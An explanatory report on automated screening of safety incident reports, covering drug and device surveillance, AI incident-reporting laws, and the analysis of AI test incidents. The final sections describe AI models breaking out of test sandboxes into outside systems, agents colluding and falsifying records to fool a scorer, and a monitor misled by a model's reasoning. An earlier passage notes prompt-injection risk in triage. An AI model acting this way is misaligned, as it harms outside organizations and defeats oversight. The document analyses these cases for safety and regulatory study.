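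A new hazard often appears first in the narrative, where the reporter can describe it without having a name for it. In *Traditional and innovative approaches for signal detection*, Tuccori, Bate and colleagues (2024) describe the ability to use uncoded information as a key benefit of language software.

Suppose an agency receives this invented report about a breathing machine:

> The patient woke up coughing and found dark specks in the mask. There was no smell of burning. The supplier replaced the machine, and the specks have not come back.

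Software could help with several tasks:

| Task | Possible result for this report |
|---|---|
| Classify | Contamination |
| Extract facts | Symptom: cough. Burning smell: no. Machine replaced: yes |
| Match duplicates | Probably the same event as a report from the supplier |
| Cluster | Belongs with other reports of dark material in masks and tubing |
| Summarize | Specks in the mask stopped after the supplier replaced the machine |
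| Rank for human reading | Read this week |

### Keyword rules

The simplest software looks for words on a list. Suppose it files a report under "contamination" if the narrative contains "foam" or "debris", and under "overheating" if it contains "burning". It will file a report of "specks" but "no burning smell" under "overheating", because it ignores the word "no", and it will miss the contamination, because "specks" isn't on the list. A programmer can add "specks" and tell the software to skip any keyword within four words after "no". But the software will then also skip "burning" in "No one noticed the burning smell", where there was a burning smell.

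Researchers still use keyword rules, partly because anyone can see why a report matched. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) applied them to 8,617 MAUDE reports on devices that pull clots out of blood vessels. The rules sorted 6,491 reports into five classes, such as hemorrhage and broken devices. The other 2,126, a quarter of the total, matched no class. Many may be unimportant, but reports of a kind of failure that nobody had thought of would also go unmatched.

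Vocabulary changes too. FDA (2026) explains that, under an executive order, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A search for the old term alone will miss some newer government documents.

### Word counts and topic models

Older statistical methods don't need a list of keywords. They reduce each narrative to word counts, so the breathing machine report becomes "specks" 2, "mask" 1, "burning" 1 and so on. A topic model then identifies groups of words that often occur in the same reports. One group might contain "specks", "mask" and "tubing", and another "burning", "smell" and "cord". An analyst names each group and can track whether it becomes more common.

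The model would treat the invented report as a mixture of the two topics. The count includes "burning" but ignores word order, so it loses the connection between "no" and "burning".

Aviation researchers have applied natural language processing to ASRS narratives since at least 2011, according to the review *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (2025). Later studies used BERT, an early transformer model, to sort accident reports by type of pilot failure. But as *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) points out, a topic or class doesn't identify the individual facts in a report or how they are connected. For example, a report under the topic "runway, vehicle, clearance" could describe a controller who forgot a vehicle or a driver who ignored the controller.

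### Embeddings

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software learns this from large amounts of text, in which words like "specks" and "powder" appear in similar surroundings. To compare two vectors, it usually calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

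Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. The invented ones below have two.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Dark specks in the mask | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.00 |
| Black powder in the tubing | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.99 |
| Battery failed overnight | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.42 |

An analyst who has read a report about specks can search for the most similar reports and find those that mention "black powder" without guessing the term. Negation remains a problem, because "a smell of burning" and "no smell of burning" often get similar vectors.

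*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested embeddings on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, many of them from the news. The database's editors link each new report to an incident by hand. The study used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. The software was trained on three-quarters of the reports and then ranked the possible incidents for reports outside the training set.

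| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Matching words | 58.4% |
| Matching words, with extra search phrases written by a language model | 70.4% |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best embedding model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

In a second experiment, the researchers added the training reports in chronological order, and the best model's score ranged from 88.3% to 95.3%. Either result would save the editors a lot of searching. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so they didn't measure whether the software can recognize a new incident, which a regulator would care about more.

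### Finding duplicates

Drug regulators have a harder time matching duplicate reports, because thousands of patients have similar reactions to the same drug. Exact matching fails if one reporter misspells a name. Fuzzy matching, which *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* describes, allows for misspellings by measuring how different two spellings are.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a statistical method to find reports of the same case in VigiBase, WHO's global database, which held 44 million reports in January 2026. The software gives a pair of reports points for each detail they share, and more points if the detail is rare. If one report in 10 names a certain drug, two reports of the same case are about 10 times as likely as two unrelated reports to both name it. If one report in 10,000 names the drug, they are about 10,000 times as likely. The points are the base-2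 logarithms of these ratios, so a match on the common drug adds 3.3 points and a match on the rare one adds 13.3. The software subtracts points for conflicting details, while missing details don't change the score.

The centre's 2017 version of its duplicate detection method used worldwide frequencies, so a drug that was rare worldwide but common in one country received too many points there. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version that uses each country's own frequencies. It also searches the narratives for dates and gives partial credit for dates a few days apart. A classifier trained on known duplicates sets the weight of each kind of evidence.

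| | Old version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: flagged pairs that were duplicates | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall: known duplicates found, by test set | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

The old version did far worse in some countries. In one African country with 19,042 reports, it would have removed 5,679 (30%) as suspected duplicates. A doctor checked 15 of the suspected pairs and found no duplicates. The new version would remove 286 reports, and six of the 15 pairs the doctor checked from its results were duplicates.

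Even with the new version, nearly half of the flagged pairs of drug reports are not duplicates, so someone should check each pair before merging it. Barrett and colleagues found that the software's mistakes tended to be unusual cases, such as different patients with many of the same symptoms, which is also how a new side effect can appear. If the software wrongly merged four of the eight liver failure reports on drug X, the signal would be much weaker.

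### Large language models

A large language model can work from written instructions instead of a list of keywords. Given the breathing machine report, it would probably record "burning smell: no" correctly and file the specks under contamination. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, found 83 studies of such models in drug safety published between January 2022 and March 2026.

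Bigger models don't always do better. In *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two research groups at the FDA compared how well Llama-4 and BioBERT, a much smaller model for biomedical text, found and marked safety information in narratives. The comparison used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Reports | BioBERT | Llama-4 |
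|---|---|---|
| Drug reports (FAERS) | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Vaccine reports (VAERS) | 0.53 | 0.31 |

BioBERT had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on 80% of the labeled reports, including most of the roughly 800 from FAERS, while Llama-4 received only instructions. The test also required the models to mark exactly where each phrase began and ended, and Llama-4 sometimes made up these positions. Wu and colleagues present the result as an illustration of what training can add, not as a judgment on large models.

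In *MADE*, Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on FDA device reports. The models chose from 1,154 labels for device and patient problems, and the average report had almost nine labels. The researchers trained some models on 298,825 reports from 2015 to 2023 and gave others, including GPT-5, instructions and ten similar reports as examples. All the models then labeled 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025. The table shows F1 averaged over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

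| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the reports | GPT-5, with ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most common (on more than 1% of training reports) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Rarest (on fewer than 0.01%, or about 30 reports) | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| All | 0.54 | 0.54 |

GPT-5's advantage on rare labels matters because new hazards start out rare. But its score of 0.34 is still low, and the test left out the newest problems by excluding labels with fewer than five reports and any introduced after 2023. The labels used as correct answers are also uncertain, because some came from manufacturers and nobody has measured how consistently people assign them.

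Newer models did poorly in a test on road accidents, partly because of how the researchers scored it. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) gave six models police narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas and compared their answers with the official codes. Two versions of GPT-5.5 did best, but the highest overall agreement was only 0.385 out of 1. The models often answered "unknown" for details such as the lighting, and the researchers counted that as wrong whenever the official record had an answer. But "unknown" was the right answer if the officer had ticked a box for "dark" without mentioning it in the narrative.

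More worryingly, a keyword program came close to the best language model after correction for chance, and a program that always gave the most common answer had the highest raw agreement. That second program doesn't read the narrative, though, and would never find an unusual crash.

### Finding 20 reports among 10,000

The same problem arises whenever the important reports are rare. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports and 20 of them describe a serious new hazard. A program that marks every report as unimportant is right 99.8% of the time but misses all 20 of the reports the agency needs to find.

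Suppose the agency uses a screen that flags 95% of the important reports (its recall) and correctly passes over 98% of the others (its specificity).

| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 200 | 219 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,780 | 9,781 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 219 flagged reports are important, a precision of 8.7%, but the screen still helps a great deal. Among all 10,000 reports, just 0.2% are important. An analyst reading 27 reports a day, the pace of the FDA's device staff in the 1990s, would need about eight working days to read the flagged reports and 370 to read all 10,000.

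How much a missed report matters depends on what it describes. If it is one of several about the same hazard, the analysts will probably find the others. But a single report revealed the danger of the breathing monitor whose leads fit into a power cord. If the screen had missed that report, the agency might not have learned of the danger until a second death. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that screens are more likely to miss reports with unusual content or wording, so a missed report may well be about something new.

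Checking a random sample of the rejected reports is a weak remedy, because an analyst who reads 500 of the 9,781 has about a 5% chance of finding the missed one. Adding a second screen of a different kind, such as keyword rules alongside a language model, and reading whatever either one flags would probably help more. The agency could also accept more false alarms to increase recall.

Agencies should be careful with vendors' precision figures. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), guidance from an international group of regulators, companies and academics, notes that a test set may need extra examples of rare events. Adding them is reasonable for measuring recall, but it inflates precision. On a test set with 1,000 important reports and 1,000 unimportant ones, the same screen would flag 950 important reports and 20 unimportant ones, so its precision would be 98% instead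 of 8.7%.

The staff of an agency that receives a dozen AI incident reports a year can read them all without screening them first. AI companies, however, need to screen the alerts from their own automated monitors. Sidhu and colleagues expect the work of checking these alerts to grow as the systems do.

### Invented and missing details

A keyword program can misfile the breathing machine report but can't add details to it. A language model might summarize the report as "foam particles in the mask", even though the patient never mentioned foam, because its training data included many accounts of the Philips recall. An analyst who later searches the summaries for "foam" would then count this report as another case of the foam problem.

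Omissions are harder to notice. Wu and colleagues warn that a summary can read well while leaving out clinically important details or overstating the drug's role. The summary "Patient found particles in mask; device replaced" is accurate, but it omits that the particles stopped after the replacement, which is the best evidence that the machine was the source. Models may also leave out an unusual detail because it doesn't fit the common pattern. In the ASRS report about the white pickup truck, a summary could easily omit the fresh white paint on the runway markings, which helped explain why the pilot didn't see the truck.

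*Confident but unsupported*, an audit of language models on liver injury from drugs, describes two related errors. A model can cite a real record for a claim that the record does not fully support, or treat a lack of evidence as a sign that a drug is safe.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, which makes audits harder but can warn that an answer is unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues tested several ways to identify a model's unreliable answers, scoring each from 0 (no better than picking answers at random) to 1 (perfect). For one Llama model, comparing five runs scored 0.57, using the probabilities the model gave to its own words scored 0.60, and asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.00. An agency therefore shouldn't use a model's stated confidence to decide which reports need human review. The probabilities worked much less well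 for reasoning models, and the researchers couldn't test this method on GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities.

Several other safeguards deal with particular errors:

- A fixed output format stops a model from adding free text where the database expects a date or a code. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) combines this with checks on content, meant to rule out errors that must never happen.
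- If the model has to quote the sentence behind each fact, simple software can check that the quotation is in the narrative. This would catch the invented foam but not the omissions. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) applies the idea of traceability to hazard scenarios based on ASRS reports.
- A model can ask for missing facts instead of guessing. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can do this when they decide if a hospital event falls under Minnesota's 29 categories of reportable harm. A model may also answer "uncertain", but only if the rules themselves leave the question open.

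The last of these resembles an ASRS callback. It would suit AI incident reports well, since the agency could send the language model's questions to the developer while the logs still exist.

### What regulators use

AI is much more common in studies than in regulators' routine work. CIOMS found that much of the work on AI in drug safety was still experimental at the end of 2025. Its list of tools in routine use includes duplicate detection in FAERS and VigiBase, automatic coding of drug names in VigiBase, and a system at the Swedish Medical Products Agency that helps triage incoming reports. Most of these tools do one narrow task, and staff can check the results. According to Wu and colleagues, duplicate detection tools can cut manual work by up to 60%.

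CIOMS recommends more human oversight where an error could do more harm. A person might make each decision with the software's help, or check decisions the software has made. Wu and colleagues would automate checks for duplicates and missing information but leave the final judgment to experts, especially on whether a drug caused an event.

The FDA also has a general-purpose assistant called Elsa, which it says can summarize adverse events. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026), a news article in the journal JMIR, reports that early versions saved time on routine tasks but sometimes made up studies or misrepresented research. The FDA released version 4.0 in May 2026. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency also merged more than 40 sources of applications and submissions into a new platform called HALO.

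The FDA lists AI redaction and digitization tools for AEMS. If software could reliably remove personal details, outside researchers might get to read the drug narratives that the FDA now withholds. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

### When the model's developer is the subject of the report

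The FDA first built Elsa on Anthropic's Claude and later switched to Google's Gemini. Using either company's model creates no obvious conflict of interest when the reports are about drugs. But if an agency used Claude to triage AI incident reports, Anthropic's model would determine how soon someone reads a report about Anthropic.

The model might favor its developer, even if nobody intended it to. The agency can test for this by changing the company's name in a set of reports and checking whether the model ranks them differently. Shared blind spots are harder to test for. If an incident happened because a model didn't recognize a dangerous request, the same model may not recognize the danger when it reads the report. The narrative might even quote the text that made the model ignore its instructions, and that text could make it do so again.

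Agarwal and colleagues warn that reporters could phrase reports, deliberately or not, in ways that influence automated decisions. A developer whose own model triages the reports could test different wordings before filing. If the agency uses that model over the internet, it may also be sending one company's confidential reports to a competitor.

An agency could reduce the first two problems by using models from two developers and having a person read every report on which the models disagree, though both models could still make the same mistake. It could also keep the reports private by running a small model on its own computers. The small Llama model did as well overall as GPT-5 on the device reports, but it comes from Meta, another AI developer, and it was trained on nearly 300,000 labeled reports, more than any AI incident agency will have for a long time.

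## What frontier AI developers must report and to whom

Agencies will accumulate AI incident reports slowly, partly because the US state laws cover so few events. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" and define the term in almost the same words. The EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", a term that covers a different set of events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports. Illinois joined them in July.

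### Which developers the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same threshold.

The threshold is based on computing power, not capability, so a company with a more efficient training method could build a very capable model that falls below it. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving such models but don't require it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, starting by January 1, 2027.

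All frontier developers have to report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company just above that threshold, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

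California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Digital Policy Alert reports that Illinois's SB 315 was signed on July 6, 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says it takes effect in 2027. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to register from January 1, 2027, but they don't have to publish safety frameworks or hire outside auditors until 2028.

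### Which definitions require actual harm

A critical safety incident is any of four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

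The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

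Under these laws, deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require actual harm, so developers don't have to report other near misses. For example, a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of its model's weights unless somebody got hurt. US medical device law is much broader in this respect, because it also covers dangerous malfunctions that haven't hurt anyone.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied reportable incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, before New York adopted California's definition.

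The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm but sets a much lower threshold. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment. The table applies both definitions to some invented events.

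| Event | US state laws | EU AI Act, if it covers the system |
|---|---|---|
| A model switches off its monitoring during routine work and hides this from its developer, but nobody is hurt | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke deception | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A thief copies a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable only if the theft counts as serious harm to property |
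| A hospital's AI system overlooks a dangerous condition, and one patient dies | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person dies | Reportable | Reportable |

The developer is the first to judge whether a deception demonstrates "materially increased" risk, a phrase the laws don't define. If the developer decides that it doesn't, the state receives no report. Philips used similar discretion when it withheld complaints about its breathing machines.

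Employees provide one check on such decisions. California and Illinois forbid developers from retaliating against staff responsible for incident risks who tell the attorney general that the company has broken the law. Illinois's auditors will provide a weaker check. They will review whether a developer follows the rules on safety frameworks, which must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, but not whether it follows the separate section that requires it to report them.

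### Deadlines and recipients

The EU column in this table covers Article 73 of the AI Act, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that one occurred | 72 hours after having facts to support a reasonable belief that one occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
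| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | National authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | No duty to publish |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

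The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. Suppose a developer's engineers find logs on March 4 showing that a model deceived them, but the company doesn't formally conclude until March 20 that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois the report is due on March 7. The same date seems to apply in New York, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) joins its two starting points with "or", so a company might argue that it has until March 23. California's SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so the deadline there could be March 19, counting from when the company found the logs, or April 4, counting from its formal conclusion.

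Frontier developers in the EU will mostly report under Article 55, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Companies that only deploy such a model have no duty under this article. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports about models and reports about high-risk products go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine them. If a frontier model fails inside a high-risk product, a national authority might therefore hold the product report while the AI Office holds the model report. European aviation avoids this problem with a central repository.

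The EU also requires providers to monitor their products after release, under Article 72 for high-risk systems and under a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Neither text specifies how to analyze the results.

### What a report contains

The state laws require the reporting form to cover four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Illinois leaves internal use out of its separate list of what a developer must disclose. An invented report could meet all these requirements in a few lines:

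> Date: March 1, 2027. Reason: deception that subverted monitoring and materially increased catastrophic risk. Description: a model writing software turned off a logging tool and told staff the tool was still running. An engineer restored it. Internal use: yes.

An analyst could do little more than file this report. A developer would probably have the missing facts or be able to find them.

| Missing fact | What the analyst can't tell without it |
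|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the public is using the same model |
| Logs | Whether the model had an innocent reason to turn off the tool |
| Permissions | What the model could have reached while nobody was monitoring it |
| Safeguards active at the time | Whether a safeguard failed or someone had already turned it off |
| Amount of use | Whether this happened once in a thousand tasks or once in a billion |
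| Earlier similar events | Whether this is the first case or the fiftieth |
| Date of discovery | Whether the developer reported on time |

Without the date of discovery, a state can't check compliance with its own deadline. The FDA at least asks device manufacturers for this date.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need organizational background, such as who approved a change to the model and which risks the company had already accepted, as well as the technical record. They also warn that the technical record may be incomplete. Investigators may not be able to trace what happened from an AI agent's memory system, and logs of users' conversations raise privacy concerns. The state reporting rules don't require developers to preserve logs after an incident.

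The four items are a legal minimum, and the states can ask for more. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), New York's office may consider requiring further information after an incident. This could matter because a developer reporting within 72 hours will often not know yet what went wrong. All three states let the developer file an amended report later but don't require one. European aviation law, by contrast, requires a company that finds a safety risk to follow up with the results of its analysis.

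New York and Illinois also require large developers to name three contacts, one of whom is responsible for receiving the state's inquiries. An analyst could ask this contact for the model version or the logs while they still exist, much as NASA's analysts call people back about their reports. But the reporting sections set no deadline for answering and don't explicitly give the state a right to the logs.

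Large developers must also send each state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. In California the developer can specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to it. An analyst might learn from these summaries which permissions and safeguards a company normally uses. However, the summaries describe what the company expects, and the incident may have happened because those expectations were wrong.

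### The offices that receive the reports

Developers and members of the public can both file reports through California's portal. The portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, appears under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center and does not include a count of reports received or information about staffing. New York's reporting duty has not yet taken effect, so of the two states' laws, only California's could already have produced mandatory reports.

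New York's reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office got its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), a little over three months before the law takes effect. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November.

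DIGIT may not need many people to read the reports, because the law covers so few companies and events. But it will need people who can judge a developer's explanation of its own logs, and they are expensive. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to share the cost of running the office. Illinois charges developers in the same way, but SB 53 contains no such fee.

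All three states must review the reports that developers file, and may review those from the public. None of the laws specifies what a review involves or sets a deadline for it. The FDA's handling of its five-day device reports showed that an agency may not read reports promptly even when it receives few of them.

A developer covered by all three laws must report the same incident to four offices, because Illinois requires a copy for its attorney general. The laws do not provide a common case number, so anyone who later combines the states' records will have to look for duplicates. The states may pass reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

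California could also stop receiving some reports. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state rule, even if the federal rule doesn't require any report to California. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report.

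### What the public will learn

California, New York and Illinois must each produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents they have reviewed. California's duty begins on January 1, 2027, New York's begins on January 1, 2028, and Illinois's first report is due by January 1, 2029. The annual reports go to the governor and the legislature and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to CalMatters (2025), California may also share the incident reports themselves with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions.

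Aggregation works well for the hundreds of thousands of records in the European aviation repository. If California reviews four incidents in a year, other developers will learn almost nothing from a total with the names removed. They would learn more from published narratives like NASA's. Even if a full narrative would identify the developer, an agency could describe how a safeguard failed without describing the model.

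### Public databases of AI incidents

Until the states publish something, outside researchers must rely mainly on collections of news stories. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Members of the public can submit reports, and a leaderboard encourages them to send more. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for AI incidents. The OECD defines an incident by actual harm, but the monitor also lists hazards, which are potential dangers.

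Both databases reflect what journalists choose to cover. Mengesha and colleagues write that the databases tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harm that is chronic or spread across many people.

The entries also vary widely in how many cases they represent. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases. The 12 entries for 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase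 measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some for harms and others for causes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to every incident. One scheme for technical causes lets labelers mark a cause as "known" or "potential", which is sensible because journalists can usually describe what happened to a victim but seldom have access to the model's logs.

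Unlike a newspaper, a developer can see what its model did and which safeguards were active, but it may never learn what happened to a user after a conversation ended. News and developer reports will also cover mostly different events. A family can tell a newspaper about a death linked to a chatbot, which the state laws usually don't require developers to report, while a model's deception of engineers inside a company may have no witnesses outside it. Researchers can use patients' charts to measure under-reporting of drug reactions, but they can't use the news to measure under-reporting by developers, because newspapers would rarely hear about the incidents that developers failed to report.

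## Case-by-case methods tried on an AI incident

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of several outside organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic has published much more about these incidents than the state laws would require, so they are a good test case for the methods that aviation and medicine use to analyze single incidents. The classifications and scores below are illustrative and don't come from Anthropic or any regulator.

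Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents on July 30. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth and published a detailed assessment. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | It used up its processing budget |
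| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied and altered user records | It lost access |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered an outside company's system after its own target shut down | It stopped after recognizing a real company |

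### Whether the law required a report

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force, and its definition of a critical safety incident probably doesn't cover the incidents. Anthropic described no deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The clause on deception probably doesn't apply either, because Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. The New York and Illinois laws probably wouldn't have covered the incidents either.

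It is harder to say whether the incident meets the EU definition. Copying a company's user records could breach data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. The answer would depend on whose records they were and whether the AI Act covers a model under test.

### Triage

An analyst who ranked reports by actual harm would put this one near the bottom. The malicious software was public for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies checking new software.

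An analyst looking for hazards, as NASA's analysts do, would rank this incident near the top. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one outside partner built all four tests. Other developers using that partner's tests might have had the same fault, which would justify an immediate alert.

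The developer's first explanation is a poor basis for triage. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends). Six weeks later, it concluded that the models had been misaligned, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. If an agency had recorded the July explanation and never followed up, its records would still give the wrong cause.

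### Matching similar events

The closest match is an attack that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, in which its models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research.

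In the Claude case, each model worked alone and used a connection that somebody had left open. In the OpenAI case, the models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out. About 1,200 agents (running copies of the models) exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

A search for misconfigured tests would therefore miss the OpenAI case. But in both cases, models faced tasks that they couldn't complete as intended. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets in OpenAI's test were impossible to break into in the required way. At Anthropic, the research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. An analyst who read these accounts together could identify a capable model with an impossible task and a route to the internet as a shared hazard. Later experiments support this. When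 Anthropic changed the instructions to let the research model give up without a penalty, the model always did so soon after losing its target.

The OpenAI case also comes closer to meeting California's definition. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. The trials were small, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI's duty to report would probably depend on whether the falsification demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

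An analyst should also match an incident from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. CNN and The Indian Express report that Meta and Google have confirmed intrusions by their own models during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 cases METR had documented by May 2026 in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and these may include more cases to match.

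The analyst would also need a counting rule. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, which Anthropic counts as one incident.

### What a callback would ask

On July 31, an analyst could have called Anthropic with several questions. The September assessment answers these four:

- **Which systems were off-limits?** The instructions didn't specify any. They said only that the model had no internet access.
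- **Which safeguards were active?** Anthropic had deliberately left out the protections against hacking that it includes in released models, as is normal in these tests.
- **Did any model try to stop?** The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times. A configuration error blocked its first attempt.
- **Would current monitors catch this?** Anthropic's new live monitors do so reliably, but a monitor that reviews records afterward would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

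The monitor missed the incident because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. A human analyst could make the same mistake. A model's reasoning, like the narrative in a pilot's report, is valuable evidence but may be wrong, so an analyst should read the record of actions first.

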